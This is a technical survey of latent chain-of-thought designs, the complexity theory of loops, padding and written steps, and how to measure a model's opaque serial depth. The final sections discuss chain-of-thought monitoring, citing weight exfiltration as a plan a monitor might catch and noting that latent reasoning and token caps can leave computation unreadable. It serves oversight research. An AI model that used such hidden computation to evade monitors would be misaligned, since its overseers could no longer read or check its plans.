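In latent chain of thought, the model feeds the hidden state it has just computed back in as its next input. A result can then go through all the layers again without being turned into text. A fixed filler token also gives a model room to compute, but it returns no results to the first layer. The best-known version of latent chain of thought is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*.

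### How Coconut works

Coconut switches between writing and latent reasoning:

1. The model reads the question and a marker that opens latent mode. Its last layer produces a hidden state at the final position.
2. An ordinary model would now score the vocabulary, pick a token and look up that token's vector. Coconut skips all this and uses the hidden state itself as the input at the next position. Hao and colleagues call this vector a continuous thought.
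3. The model repeats this for a set number of thoughts. Each one occupies a position in the sequence, and later positions can attend to it.
4. A second marker closes latent mode, and the model writes its answer in words.

Hao and colleagues also trained a small classifier to decide when to stop. It worked about as well as a fixed number of thoughts, so they mostly used the fixed number.

A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it has to learn to use them. Training starts with ordinary written solutions and replaces the steps with vectors, beginning with the first. For a mathematics problem with a three-step solution, the stages look like this:

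| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 vectors, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 vectors, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 vectors, answer |

A final stage removes any written steps still left in longer solutions but keeps the number of vectors at six. The training loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors have to help predict what comes next but don't have to reproduce the steps they replace.

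Hao and colleagues tested Coconut with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles. In ProntoQA, the model applies stated rules about invented categories. In ProsQA, which they created for the paper, it has to find a path through a network of such rules with many dead ends. The next table gives accuracy in percent, then the average number of tokens, using the paper's counting method.

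| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 (25.0 tokens) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |
| Same stages, nothing in place of removed steps | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |

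On GSM8K, six vectors recovered two-thirds of the gain from written reasoning. Pause tokens recovered much less, so feeding results back mattered there. On the logic puzzles, the vectors made almost no difference. A model trained in the same stages without vectors did nearly as well as Coconut, which suggests that gradually removing the written steps produced the improvement.

The staged training was essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model with six vectors from the start, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly below the model trained to answer immediately.

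Coconut's token counts are exactly six higher than those for immediate answers on all three tests. The paper evidently counts each of the six vectors as a token, although none appears in the output. It does not count the pause tokens, which also take computation. The text Coconut wrote on GSM8K averaged 2.2 tokens.

### How one vector could hold several paths

A written token commits the model to one next step. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this commitment allows precise computation but risks an early mistake. Hao and colleagues proposed that a continuous thought can hold several candidate steps at once, so the model can eliminate the bad ones later. Researchers call this superposition.

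Hao and colleagues tested whether Coconut's latent thoughts keep several routes open by making the model return to words early. In one ProsQA puzzle, the first step could lead to any of four categories. After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 33%. After two thoughts, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which can be reached only through a different first step, so the model had not ruled out that route after its first thought.

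Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can search a network this way. The model receives a list of one-way links, a starting point and two possible destinations, exactly one of which is reachable. Each point has its own vector. After c thoughts, the current thought is

t_c = (sum of the vectors of all points reachable within c steps) / √n_c

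where n_c is the number of those points. The division keeps the length of the vector at 1.

The two layers extend the search by one step. The first layer copies each link's start and end points to a single position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the links that start at a point it already contains and adds their end points to itself. The MLP then removes weak traces of other points and gives the remaining points equal weight.

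Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and the question is whether F or H can be reached from A.

| Thoughts so far | Links followed in this step | Points in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A | 1.00 |
| 1 | A→B, A→C | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| 2 | B→D, C→E | A, B, C, D, E | 0.45 |
| 3 | E→F | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.41 |

To answer, the model compares the last vector with those of the two destinations. F has a weight of 0.41 and H has none, so the answer is F. A model that writes one point at a time must choose between B and C at the start. If it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

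The number of thoughts needed grows with the longest distance between two points in the network. In the best known method with written reasoning, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points, but nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many. The construction also needs wide hidden states, because the vectors for all vocabulary entries must be at right angles to each other.

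Training can produce something similar. Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions with three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them. With written reasoning, the same model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model solved 83%, while guessing would solve 50%. The continuous thoughts were much more similar to the vectors of reachable points than to those of unreachable ones. Unlike in the proof, the weights were unequal, and they were larger for the points reached most recently and for those along the correct path.

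The training data included only one correct path per puzzle, so the model was not explicitly trained to keep track of the others. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why it did so anyway, based on a simplified two-layer model. During training, the strength with which the model follows links from its current points stays bounded, which keeps it from settling on one path too early.

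### When superposition appears and when it collapses

These results came from small models trained for one kind of puzzle. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in three settings and found it in only one.

The first setting used existing models without further training. In a method called Soft Thinking, the model's next input is an average of all token vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues ran it on Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and, at regular intervals, replaced the average with the vector of the most likely token. The model's hidden states barely changed, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the vectors point in the same direction).

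Most mixtures already contained little besides that one token. When several tokens had substantial probability, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions, not alternative lines of reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also gave Pythia-1B, another pretrained model, equal mixtures of random tokens. Its last layers still moved toward a single prediction. This tendency was absent in a copy with random weights and grew during pretraining, so it seems to come from learning to predict the next token.

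In the second setting, they trained GPT-2 and three newer models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA with Coconut's stages. Removing the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-2 scored 99% with or without them. Before the first thought, each model already gave its final answer a clearly higher probability than the other possible answer, so the models had learned to find the answer in a single pass and then carry it along.

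This weakens Hao and colleagues' interpretation of their ProsQA result and fits their own finding that leaving the thoughts out of training barely reduced performance. It does not show what happens on GSM8K, where the vectors had clearly helped, because Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not run the removal test there.

In the third setting, models were trained from scratch. Their continuous thoughts did give weight to several possible next steps, and a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. Guessing between the two destinations would give 50%, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted the model's way of answering as well as its search. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much reasoning the thoughts contained. Still, unlike the pretrained models, these models depended on their thoughts.

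Width mattered more than depth. At about 15 million parameters each, a model with two layers and hidden states of 768 numbers scored 96%, while one with 12 layers and hidden states of 320 numbers scored 72%. The narrower model scored almost as well without its latent thoughts as with them. A wider vector has more room for separate points, as the two-layer proof would suggest.

Superposition has appeared in models that learned a search task with latent thoughts from the beginning and had wide enough hidden states. It collapsed, or never developed, in the pretrained models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested. A latent step can still be useful without superposition, because the step carries an intermediate result back to the first layer.

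### Closing the gap with written reasoning

Coconut fell short of written reasoning on GSM8K, and latent reasoning at first fell further behind in larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on mathematics in models with more than 1 billion parameters.

They give two reasons for the weakness of earlier methods. Most still produce their vectors one after another, which takes time, and the training gives the vectors no direct target, so they can drift away from useful calculations. Their own design, LOTUS, addresses both by combining pause tokens with looping. It places 150 extra positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of a written solution. The model processes all 150 positions at once,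 then repeats:

h⁽⁰⁾ = f(E)

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾), for t = 1, …, 6

Here f is the whole language model, which can also attend to the question, E contains the learned starting vectors for the extra positions, and h contains their hidden states. After the last loop, training passes the state at each position through the output layer that normally turns hidden states into words, and compares the result with a particular token of the written solution. A second term in the loss trains the model to give the right answer from these states. In use, the model never writes the intermediate tokens.

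Fan and colleagues trained three models on 385,000 school mathematics problems. The next table shows the models' accuracy on GSM8K in percent. The earlier method in the comparison, CODI with SIM-CoT, produces one vector per step and trains a separate decoder to translate each vector into its written step.

| Model | Answer only | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
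| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS reduced the gap with written reasoning on GSM8K from 9.2 points to 1.5, and adding CODI's training signal reduced it to 0.9. On three other sets of school problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9% and written reasoning 62.1%. But almost all the GSM8K solutions have at most six steps, and the written reasoning in the comparison consists of short expressions. Nobody has shown that the method can replace thousands of tokens of reasoning on hard problems.

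Both the loops and the direct targets contributed. Without the targets, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.3%. Separate models trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. The six-loop model did slightly worse when Fan and colleagues ran it for a seventh loop. With one position per block instead of 25, the score was 49.7%.

LOTUS finished its reasoning in 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for reasoning written out as expressions. When the written solutions used full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with nearly equal accuracy.

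LOTUS takes less time but does much more arithmetic. By the formula, it makes seven passes over 150 positions, or 1,050 position passes. Hao and colleagues' written solutions to the same test averaged 25 tokens, including the answer. If the Llama solutions were about as long, LOTUS used roughly 40 times as much computation for its reasoning as the model that wrote its reasoning out. It was still faster because the GPU handled the 150 positions in parallel. Increasing the number of positions from 6 to 300 added only 30 milliseconds.

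The hidden states in LOTUS are easier to interpret than Coconut's, because training ties them to words. When Fan and colleagues converted the states into tokens, the top choice matched the written solution at 71% of positions. In 64% of cases, the top five choices at some position included an intermediate number that appears only in a different valid solution. This resembles superposition, but the researchers did not test whether the model used the alternative solution. An overseer needs access to the hidden states to read any of this, because the output contains only the answer.

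*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (October 2026) describes another design that refines a fixed set of latent vectors together instead of producing them one by one.

### A vocabulary without words

A model can also reason in tokens that have no meaning to people. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) of IBM added 64 new symbols to a model's vocabulary and trained it to write a sequence of up to 128 of them before its answer. They call this Abstract Chain-of-Thought.

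The symbols start out with random vectors, so the model first has to learn how to use them. In the first phase of training, each example contains a question, a written solution, a string of symbols and the answer. The symbols can attend to the written solution but the answer can't, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the hidden states at the symbols. In the second phase, the model generates symbols from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning rewards symbol strings that lead to good answers.

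The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several texts. HotpotQA scores measure how closely the answer's words match the reference. The token counts include symbols, written reasoning and the answer.

| Test | Written reasoning | Tokens | Abstract symbols | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
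| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

On MATH-500, the model used 11.6 times fewer tokens and scored less than two points lower. The AIME result is harder to interpret because the model may have done much of its reasoning in ordinary tokens. At most 128 of the 3,438 tokens can be symbols, so the model wrote more than 3,300 ordinary tokens afterward.

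The order of the symbols matters. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, and when they cut each string to 32 symbols, it fell to 84.6%. Pause tokens did worse than either, at 78.6%. Unlike a pause token, a choice among 64 symbols can carry up to 6 bits back to the first layer. That is far less than a continuous thought could carry, but it lets later steps depend on earlier ones.

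### Words and vectors together

Coconut leaves out the words, but a model can also write normally and pass hidden states along at the same time. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine each new token with the last layer's hidden state from the position before:

next input = (W_H × h) ⊙ σ(W_G × e)

Here h is the previous hidden state, e is the vector of the token just written, and W_H and W_G are learned matrices. The function σ turns the token's part into numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two parts number by number, so the token scales each number in the hidden state's part. The first layer receives all 1,536 numbers of the hidden state, whereas an ordinary transformer passes on only a token of at most 17 bits. Combining the state and token this way adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

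Training this way one token at a time would be slow. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their 1-billion-parameter models normally for the first 75% of the text. They then ran some batches through the model two or three times, giving each position the state that its neighbor had produced in the previous run. With at most two runs, the feedback was unstable over longer sequences, but giving 3% of all batches a third run kept it stable.

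After training on 400 billion tokens and instruction tuning, the best full-bandwidth model scored 68.1% on GSM8K without the feedback and 70.7% with it. A second pass over the prompt raised the score to 73.1%. Ordinary transformers scored 68.4% after training on the same amount of text and 70.1% after 1 trillion tokens. The full-bandwidth model used 1.5 times as much training computation as the ordinary transformer trained on 400 billion tokens. But its scores with and without feedback come from the same weights, so extra training can't explain the difference between them.

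Before the instruction training, the feedback often shortened the written solutions. The effect was weaker after the training, or when the prompt contained solved examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that imitating ordinary written solutions teaches the model to go back to writing everything out. They also point out that the feedback makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

### How a meter would count these steps

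A Coconut model that takes k latent steps before an answer of A tokens makes about k + A forward passes but emits only the A tokens. Each latent step takes as much computation as a written token, apart from the work of choosing a word. The next table compares the designs for a ten-token answer, using the earlier example of a model with 10 billion parameters and 40 layers. The computation figures exclude the prompt and attention's comparisons between positions.

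| Design | Text tokens | FLOPs | Layers in series | What a person can read besides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens of written reasoning | 110 | 2.2 trillion | 4,400 | The written reasoning |
| Coconut with 100 latent steps | 10 | 2.2 trillion | 4,400 | Nothing |
| 100 abstract symbols | 10, plus 100 symbols | 2.2 trillion | 4,400 | Symbols without a known meaning |
| LOTUS with 150 positions and six loops | 10 | At least 21.2 trillion | 680 | Nothing |
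| Full-bandwidth transformer, 100 tokens of reasoning | 110 | 2.2 trillion | 4,400 | Text that may omit part of the reasoning |

A cap on text still limits Coconut's computation if k, the number of continuous thoughts, has a known maximum. Hao and colleagues fixed k, so anyone who knew its value could add it to the token count. If a classifier decides when to stop, the software needs to limit the number of continuous thoughts or record it. Counting the positions the model has processed would also work, because each continuous thought occupies one.

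Counting positions understates how much computation LOTUS does, because it passes over the same 150 positions seven times. An accurate measure has to multiply the positions by the passes. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) suggests treating the loop count as an explicit budget for latent computation, separate from the visible tokens.

Abstract symbols are the easiest to count, since the model generates them like any other token. An output-token cap that includes them limits computation and serial depth as it would for written reasoning. If the software removes the symbols before it counts the output, the cap does not apply to them. Counting the symbols does not make the reasoning readable.

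The full-bandwidth transformer still makes one forward pass for each token it writes, so an output-token cap still limits how much it computes while writing. However, the text no longer has to contain the results that one step passes to the next. The cap also does not count the optional second pass over the prompt.

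## What can be computed with loops, padding or written steps

Loops, filler and latent vectors all let a model compute without writing, but they cannot all replace the same written steps. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, can partly determine which steps each one can replace, for every possible set of weights. Its results describe how the number of loops, filler positions or written tokens must grow as the input gets longer.

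### Circuits and four classes of problems

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute one bit from other bits. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The number of gates measures total computation, and the circuit's depth, the longest path from input to output, measures how much of it must happen in sequence.

A complexity class groups problems by how these quantities grow with the input length n. The first three classes below consist of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, meaning the number of gates may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ.

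| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, and a depth that stays the same for all n | Adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Parity: deciding whether the number of 1s is odd |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs, and a depth that grows like log n | Combining n rearrangements of five objects into one |
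| P | Any algorithm whose running time grows polynomially | Working out the output of a given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it. Parity is in TC0 but provably not in AC0, so TC0 is larger than AC0. Most researchers expect NC1 to be larger than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

The rearrangements in the NC1 example are hard because their order matters. If the task were to turn a dial with 60 positions n times, a circuit could add up the turns, and the problem would be in TC0.

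### One pass, with and without filler

A forward pass runs a fixed number of layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce it. He and colleagues explain that the circuit's complexity class depends on numerical precision. If every number in the network has a constant number of bits, a forward pass can compute only functions in AC0. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, the network can average over all positions accurately enough to count, and the limit becomes TC0. A real model has a fixed precision and a maximum input length, so neither description fits it exactly.

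Filler, which theorists call padding, lets a transformer compute everything in the class. London and Kanade (2025) proved this in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* by translating circuits into transformers. They assign one filler position to each gate and to each wire between gates. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires, and the next combines them at the gates. Two transformer layers can therefore compute one layer of gates, however many gates it has.

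With constant precision and polynomially many pause tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0. Without pause tokens they can solve strictly fewer, at least if each input length may have its own weights. With logarithmic precision and pause tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC0, but London and Kanade could not prove that they solve fewer without pause tokens.

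*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that padded transformers can reach TC0 with a single set of weights for all input lengths. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that changing the type of attention, widening the hidden states or raising precision above logarithmic does not change the class of problems that padded transformers can solve.

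These proofs can require a lot of filler. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses n³ filler positions to check a condition on every combination of three positions, so a 100-token input needs a million.

London and Kanade also trained two-layer models to compute parity. Without pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by an input length of 100 bits. With one pause token per bit, the models did much better on long inputs, but only because they were also trained on what to compute at each pause. None of the models trained on the final answer alone beat chance at any length.

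Filler tokens add no serial depth, so a model given any polynomial number of them still cannot solve a problem outside TC0. Adding a fixed number of latent vectors, such as Coconut's six, does not remove this limit either. He et al. show that any fixed number of passes still amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, even if the passes exchange vectors instead of tokens.

### A few loops over many positions

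Loops can take a transformer beyond TC0 if their number grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that about log₂ n loops are enough to combine n rearrangements. How the rearrangements are grouped doesn't affect the result, so the model can combine neighboring groups in parallel, as in the earlier example of adding numbers in pairs. Each loop doubles the size of the groups, so 1,024 rearrangements take 10 loops and a million take 20.

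The same proof covers all regular languages, which are the problems that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed how loops can solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another. Let B_ℓ(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2^ℓ links leads from i to j. Then

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if, for some point k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

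Each loop doubles the length of the paths the model can detect. The model uses a separate filler position to check each combination of i, k and j, so a graph with n points needs n³ filler positions. A graph with 128 points takes only seven loops but about 2.1 million filler positions. This method keeps the serial depth low by doing far more computation in parallel. The search with continuous thoughts described earlier needs no filler, but it takes one thought for each link it extends the search.

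Transformers with polynomially many filler positions and a loop count that grows as a fixed power of log n can solve exactly the problems in the class NC. These are the problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

### How far written steps reach

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer with t written steps can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In the other direction, an ordinary algorithm can simulate those t written steps in a time of roughly t² + n². The number of written steps therefore determines which problems a transformer can solve:

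| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, including the rearrangement task |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

The results assume logarithmic precision. The constructions also use idealized attention that considers only the best-matching positions, and a slightly modified rescaling of hidden states.

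About log n loops can compute more than log n written steps, if NC1 is larger than TC0. Written steps are more limited because a short text has few possible versions. With a vocabulary of two symbols, ten tokens can form only 1,024 texts, and a shallow circuit can check all of them at once. A loop updates the hidden states at every position, which together hold far more information than ten tokens.

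### Exchanging written steps for loops

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a looped transformer can reproduce T written steps with T loops, though many problems need far fewer. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) treats a problem as a circuit to be evaluated. Written reasoning works through the gates one at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the circuit's size. A model that uses loops or latent vectors can evaluate a whole layer of gates at once, so the number of loops or vectors grows only with the circuit's depth. Both methods need hidden states wide enough to hold all the intermediate results.

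Some computations have no known parallel shortcut. For these, *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* proves that running r loops per token can cut the number of written tokens by a factor of r. A computation that takes 32,000 written tokens without loops would take 1,000 with 32 loops per token. The proof assumes that the KV cache already holds the input in a suitable arrangement and does not count the computation needed to put it there. It also limits how large r can be relative to the memory the computation uses.

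Written steps have an advantage over latent steps when an algorithm needs random choices. Software usually picks each written token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model can use its own text as a source of randomness. For example, it could estimate how many solutions a logical formula has by testing random candidates. Xu and Sato treat latent steps as deterministic and prove, under an unproved assumption about such counting problems, that they can't always match these estimates. This argument does not apply directly to Huginn, because its loops start from random numbers.

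### One task by every route

Suppose a model has to combine 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. The next table shows what each method needs before the model can answer.

| Route | Written tokens | Hidden steps | Filler positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the running result after every item | 1,024 | None | None |
| Combine blocks of 32 with loops, then write the running result after each block | 32 | 5 loops | None |
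| Loop over the input | None | 10 loops | None |
| Use an ordinary model with enough layers | None | 45 different layers | None |
| Keep one running result in each latent vector | None | 1,024 latent vectors | None |
| Add filler to a model with a fixed number of layers | None | None | No polynomial number is enough for all n, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

The loop counts and the 45 layers follow from the constructions in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. The looped model runs a block of eight layers ten times, then nine more layers once, for a total of 89 layer passes. The ordinary model can use different weights in every layer and needs only 4 × 10 + 5 = 45 layers. The row with blocks of 32 combines two of the other methods.

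Following a chain of pointers is similar. Suppose every point in a large set has a pointer to another point, and the model has to report where 1,024 hops lead. It can write one point per hop, which takes 1,024 tokens. With loops, it can work out where two hops lead from every point, then four, then eight, doubling the distance each round and finishing in ten rounds.

Saunshi and colleagues trained small models on a similar task that required hopping back through a sequence of letters 32 times. One layer looped six times got 99.5% right, compared with 99.6% for six different layers and 49% for one layer without loops. Six passes are too few to follow 32 hops one at a time, so the models must have learned to combine hops.

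### Which limits depend on unproved assumptions

The constructions above and the TC0 upper bound for fixed-depth transformers are proved. Most claims about what a design *cannot* do also assume that two complexity classes differ.

| Statement | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| A fixed number of layers cannot combine arbitrarily many rearrangements, even with polynomially many filler tokens | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
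| About log n loops can solve problems that log n written steps cannot | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Loops that grow as a power of log n cannot solve every problem in P | NC ≠ P |
| Deterministic latent steps cannot match written steps on some approximate counting problems | Some of these estimates require randomness |

He and colleagues still listed TC0 ≠ NC1 as open in September 2026. If the two classes are equal, a transformer with some fixed number of layers and enough filler could combine any number of rearrangements, because padded transformers can solve everything in TC0. Filler could then replace written steps on this task.

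The limits for constant precision are more certain. Parity is outside AC0, so a constant-precision transformer of fixed depth cannot compute it for all input lengths, even with polynomially many filler tokens.

### Why trained models can do better or worse

These theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit, so a model with a fixed number of layers may still solve every input it receives in practice. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

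Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the rearrangement task, without written steps. The longest sequence the models could handle doubled with about every five added layers. Widening the hidden states helped far less. For six-layer models, a formula fitted to the results implies that doubling the width from 512 to 1,024 numbers lengthened that sequence by only about seven items.

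He and colleagues also found that depth sets the limit. Their models tracked about 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, while Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives only about 31 for eight layers. The theory correctly predicts that more layers allow much longer inputs, but the actual length depends heavily on training and on how researchers measure success.

Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. He and colleagues tested four-layer models on a related task that also has 60 possible results but lies within TC0, so some fixed-depth circuit can solve it perfectly. Without written steps, the models scored only 25% at 128 items.

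In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow pointers around a cycle. One model looped four layers eight times, and the other had 32 different layers. On cycles of 16 points, the looped model learned to follow up to 15 hops in all five training runs. At the same learning rate, the unlooped model failed in all five runs. It succeeded in four of five at a lower rate, so it had enough layers for the task but had failed to learn it at the higher rate.

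On cycles of 32 points, the best of three looped models followed only six hops, and the ordinary models never followed more than one. Following 15 hops by repeated doubling takes about four rounds, so a lack of depth probably does not explain these failures either.

The number of written steps a trained model needs also depends on how it learned. Xu and Sato's models combined 64 rearrangements perfectly with six loops but failed with four, which matches log₂ 64 = 6. With written reasoning, 32 steps were enough but 16 were not. He et al. tried to train models to skip some of the running results, but every model failed unless it wrote all of them.

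Loops were less accurate than written steps on at least one of the tasks that Xu and Sato tested. On edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into another, eight loops gave 91% accuracy and 64 written steps gave 95%.

Large language models can also fall well short of what the theory allows. A suitably trained transformer could handle any number of rearrangements by writing down the result of each one. But when He and colleagues described the rearrangement task in words to Qwen3-32B and let it reason at full length, it got 62% right with four rearrangements and 29% with eight.

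### Which tasks a token cap can restrain

Without a limit on loops, an output-token cap cannot stop a model from doing tasks that have a fast parallel method, provided the model has learned the method and has enough positions to carry it out. These tasks include combining rearrangements, following pointers, evaluating logical formulas and checking whether two points are connected. Even a limit of 32 loops per token would hardly matter, because a group that doubles in size with every loop covers more than four billion items after 32 loops. Tasks within TC0, such as parity and multiplication, do not need more loops as the input grows.

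Other tasks need many sequential steps, unless NC = P. Evaluating a very deep circuit is an example, because each layer of gates needs the results of the one before, and no general shortcut is known. The steps can be written tokens, loops or latent vectors. If the number of loops per token has no limit, a model could do all the steps before it writes its first token, and an output-token cap would not limit that computation.

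If the software limits the number of loops per token, a token cap still limits these tasks, but less tightly than in an ordinary transformer. Suppose a model evaluates one layer of gates per loop and can run at most 32 loops per token. A circuit with 100,000 layers would then take at least 3,125 tokens, so the model could not finish it this way under a 1,000-token cap.

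## Measuring the depth of computation between readable tokens

The theorems in the previous section describe how depth has to grow as inputs get longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how circuits can also be used to calculate a single model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can do between readable points.

### Why hidden depth matters for oversight

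Opaque serial depth makes an argument by Korbak and colleagues more precise. They expect that an AI would need to plan to cause the most severe harms, such as secretly copying its own weights to an outside computer. Planning requires working memory to store intermediate results and return to them. An ordinary transformer can send results back to its first layer only through tokens, so a long enough plan has to pass through the chain of thought. If people can read the chain of thought, a monitor might catch the plan.

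Korbak and colleagues distinguish between models that need to write out their reasoning and models that merely tend to. A model that merely tends to might stop if its developer penalizes long answers, or if it learns that someone is reading. The need lasts as long as the task takes more serial steps than the model can do between tokens.

The argument therefore depends on whether dangerous tasks exceed that limit. Korbak and colleagues think many do, but they leave the question open and expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models get better at reasoning internally. Opaque serial depth measures the model's limit but doesn't estimate how much depth a dangerous plan would need.

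### Turning a network into a circuit

Counting layers is the obvious way to measure depth, but it is unclear what counts as a layer. A step that rescales the hidden state might be a layer of its own or part of another one, and an attention layer does more in series than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. The wires in their circuits carry numbers with a fixed precision, and each gate does one of two things:

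- It combines two numbers by an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one.
- It transforms one number with a function made of smooth pieces, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Each gate adds 1 to the depth. A gate takes at most two inputs, so adding n numbers in pairs has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. The depth of a network that computes a function f is

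depth(f) = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without this limit, any network would look shallow, because a huge table listing the answer to every possible input could replace it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate opaque serial depth by joining all the forward passes behind an answer into one large circuit and marking some points in it as readable. The longest path between two readable points, with no other readable point along the way, determines the depth. If every token counts as readable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass at the longest context, however much text the model writes.

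Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. The algorithm uses the network's own operations:

1. Start at a readable output.
2. Trace every path backward through the operations that feed it, and stop at readable inputs.
3. Add up the depth of the operations along each path.
4. Take the largest total over all readable outputs.

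Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Multiplying by weights | Adding the results | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0, since there is only one input | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2, to add four numbers | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2, to add four numbers | none | 3 |
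| Total | | | | 9 |

With 4,000 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each of the two sums would take 12 rounds instead of two. The depth would rise from 9 to 29, and the number of multiplications from 24 to about 16 million.

### Gemma 3 and other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole context, which gives a depth of 181 at the maximum of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token and scoring the vocabulary add 48, so the total is

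22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

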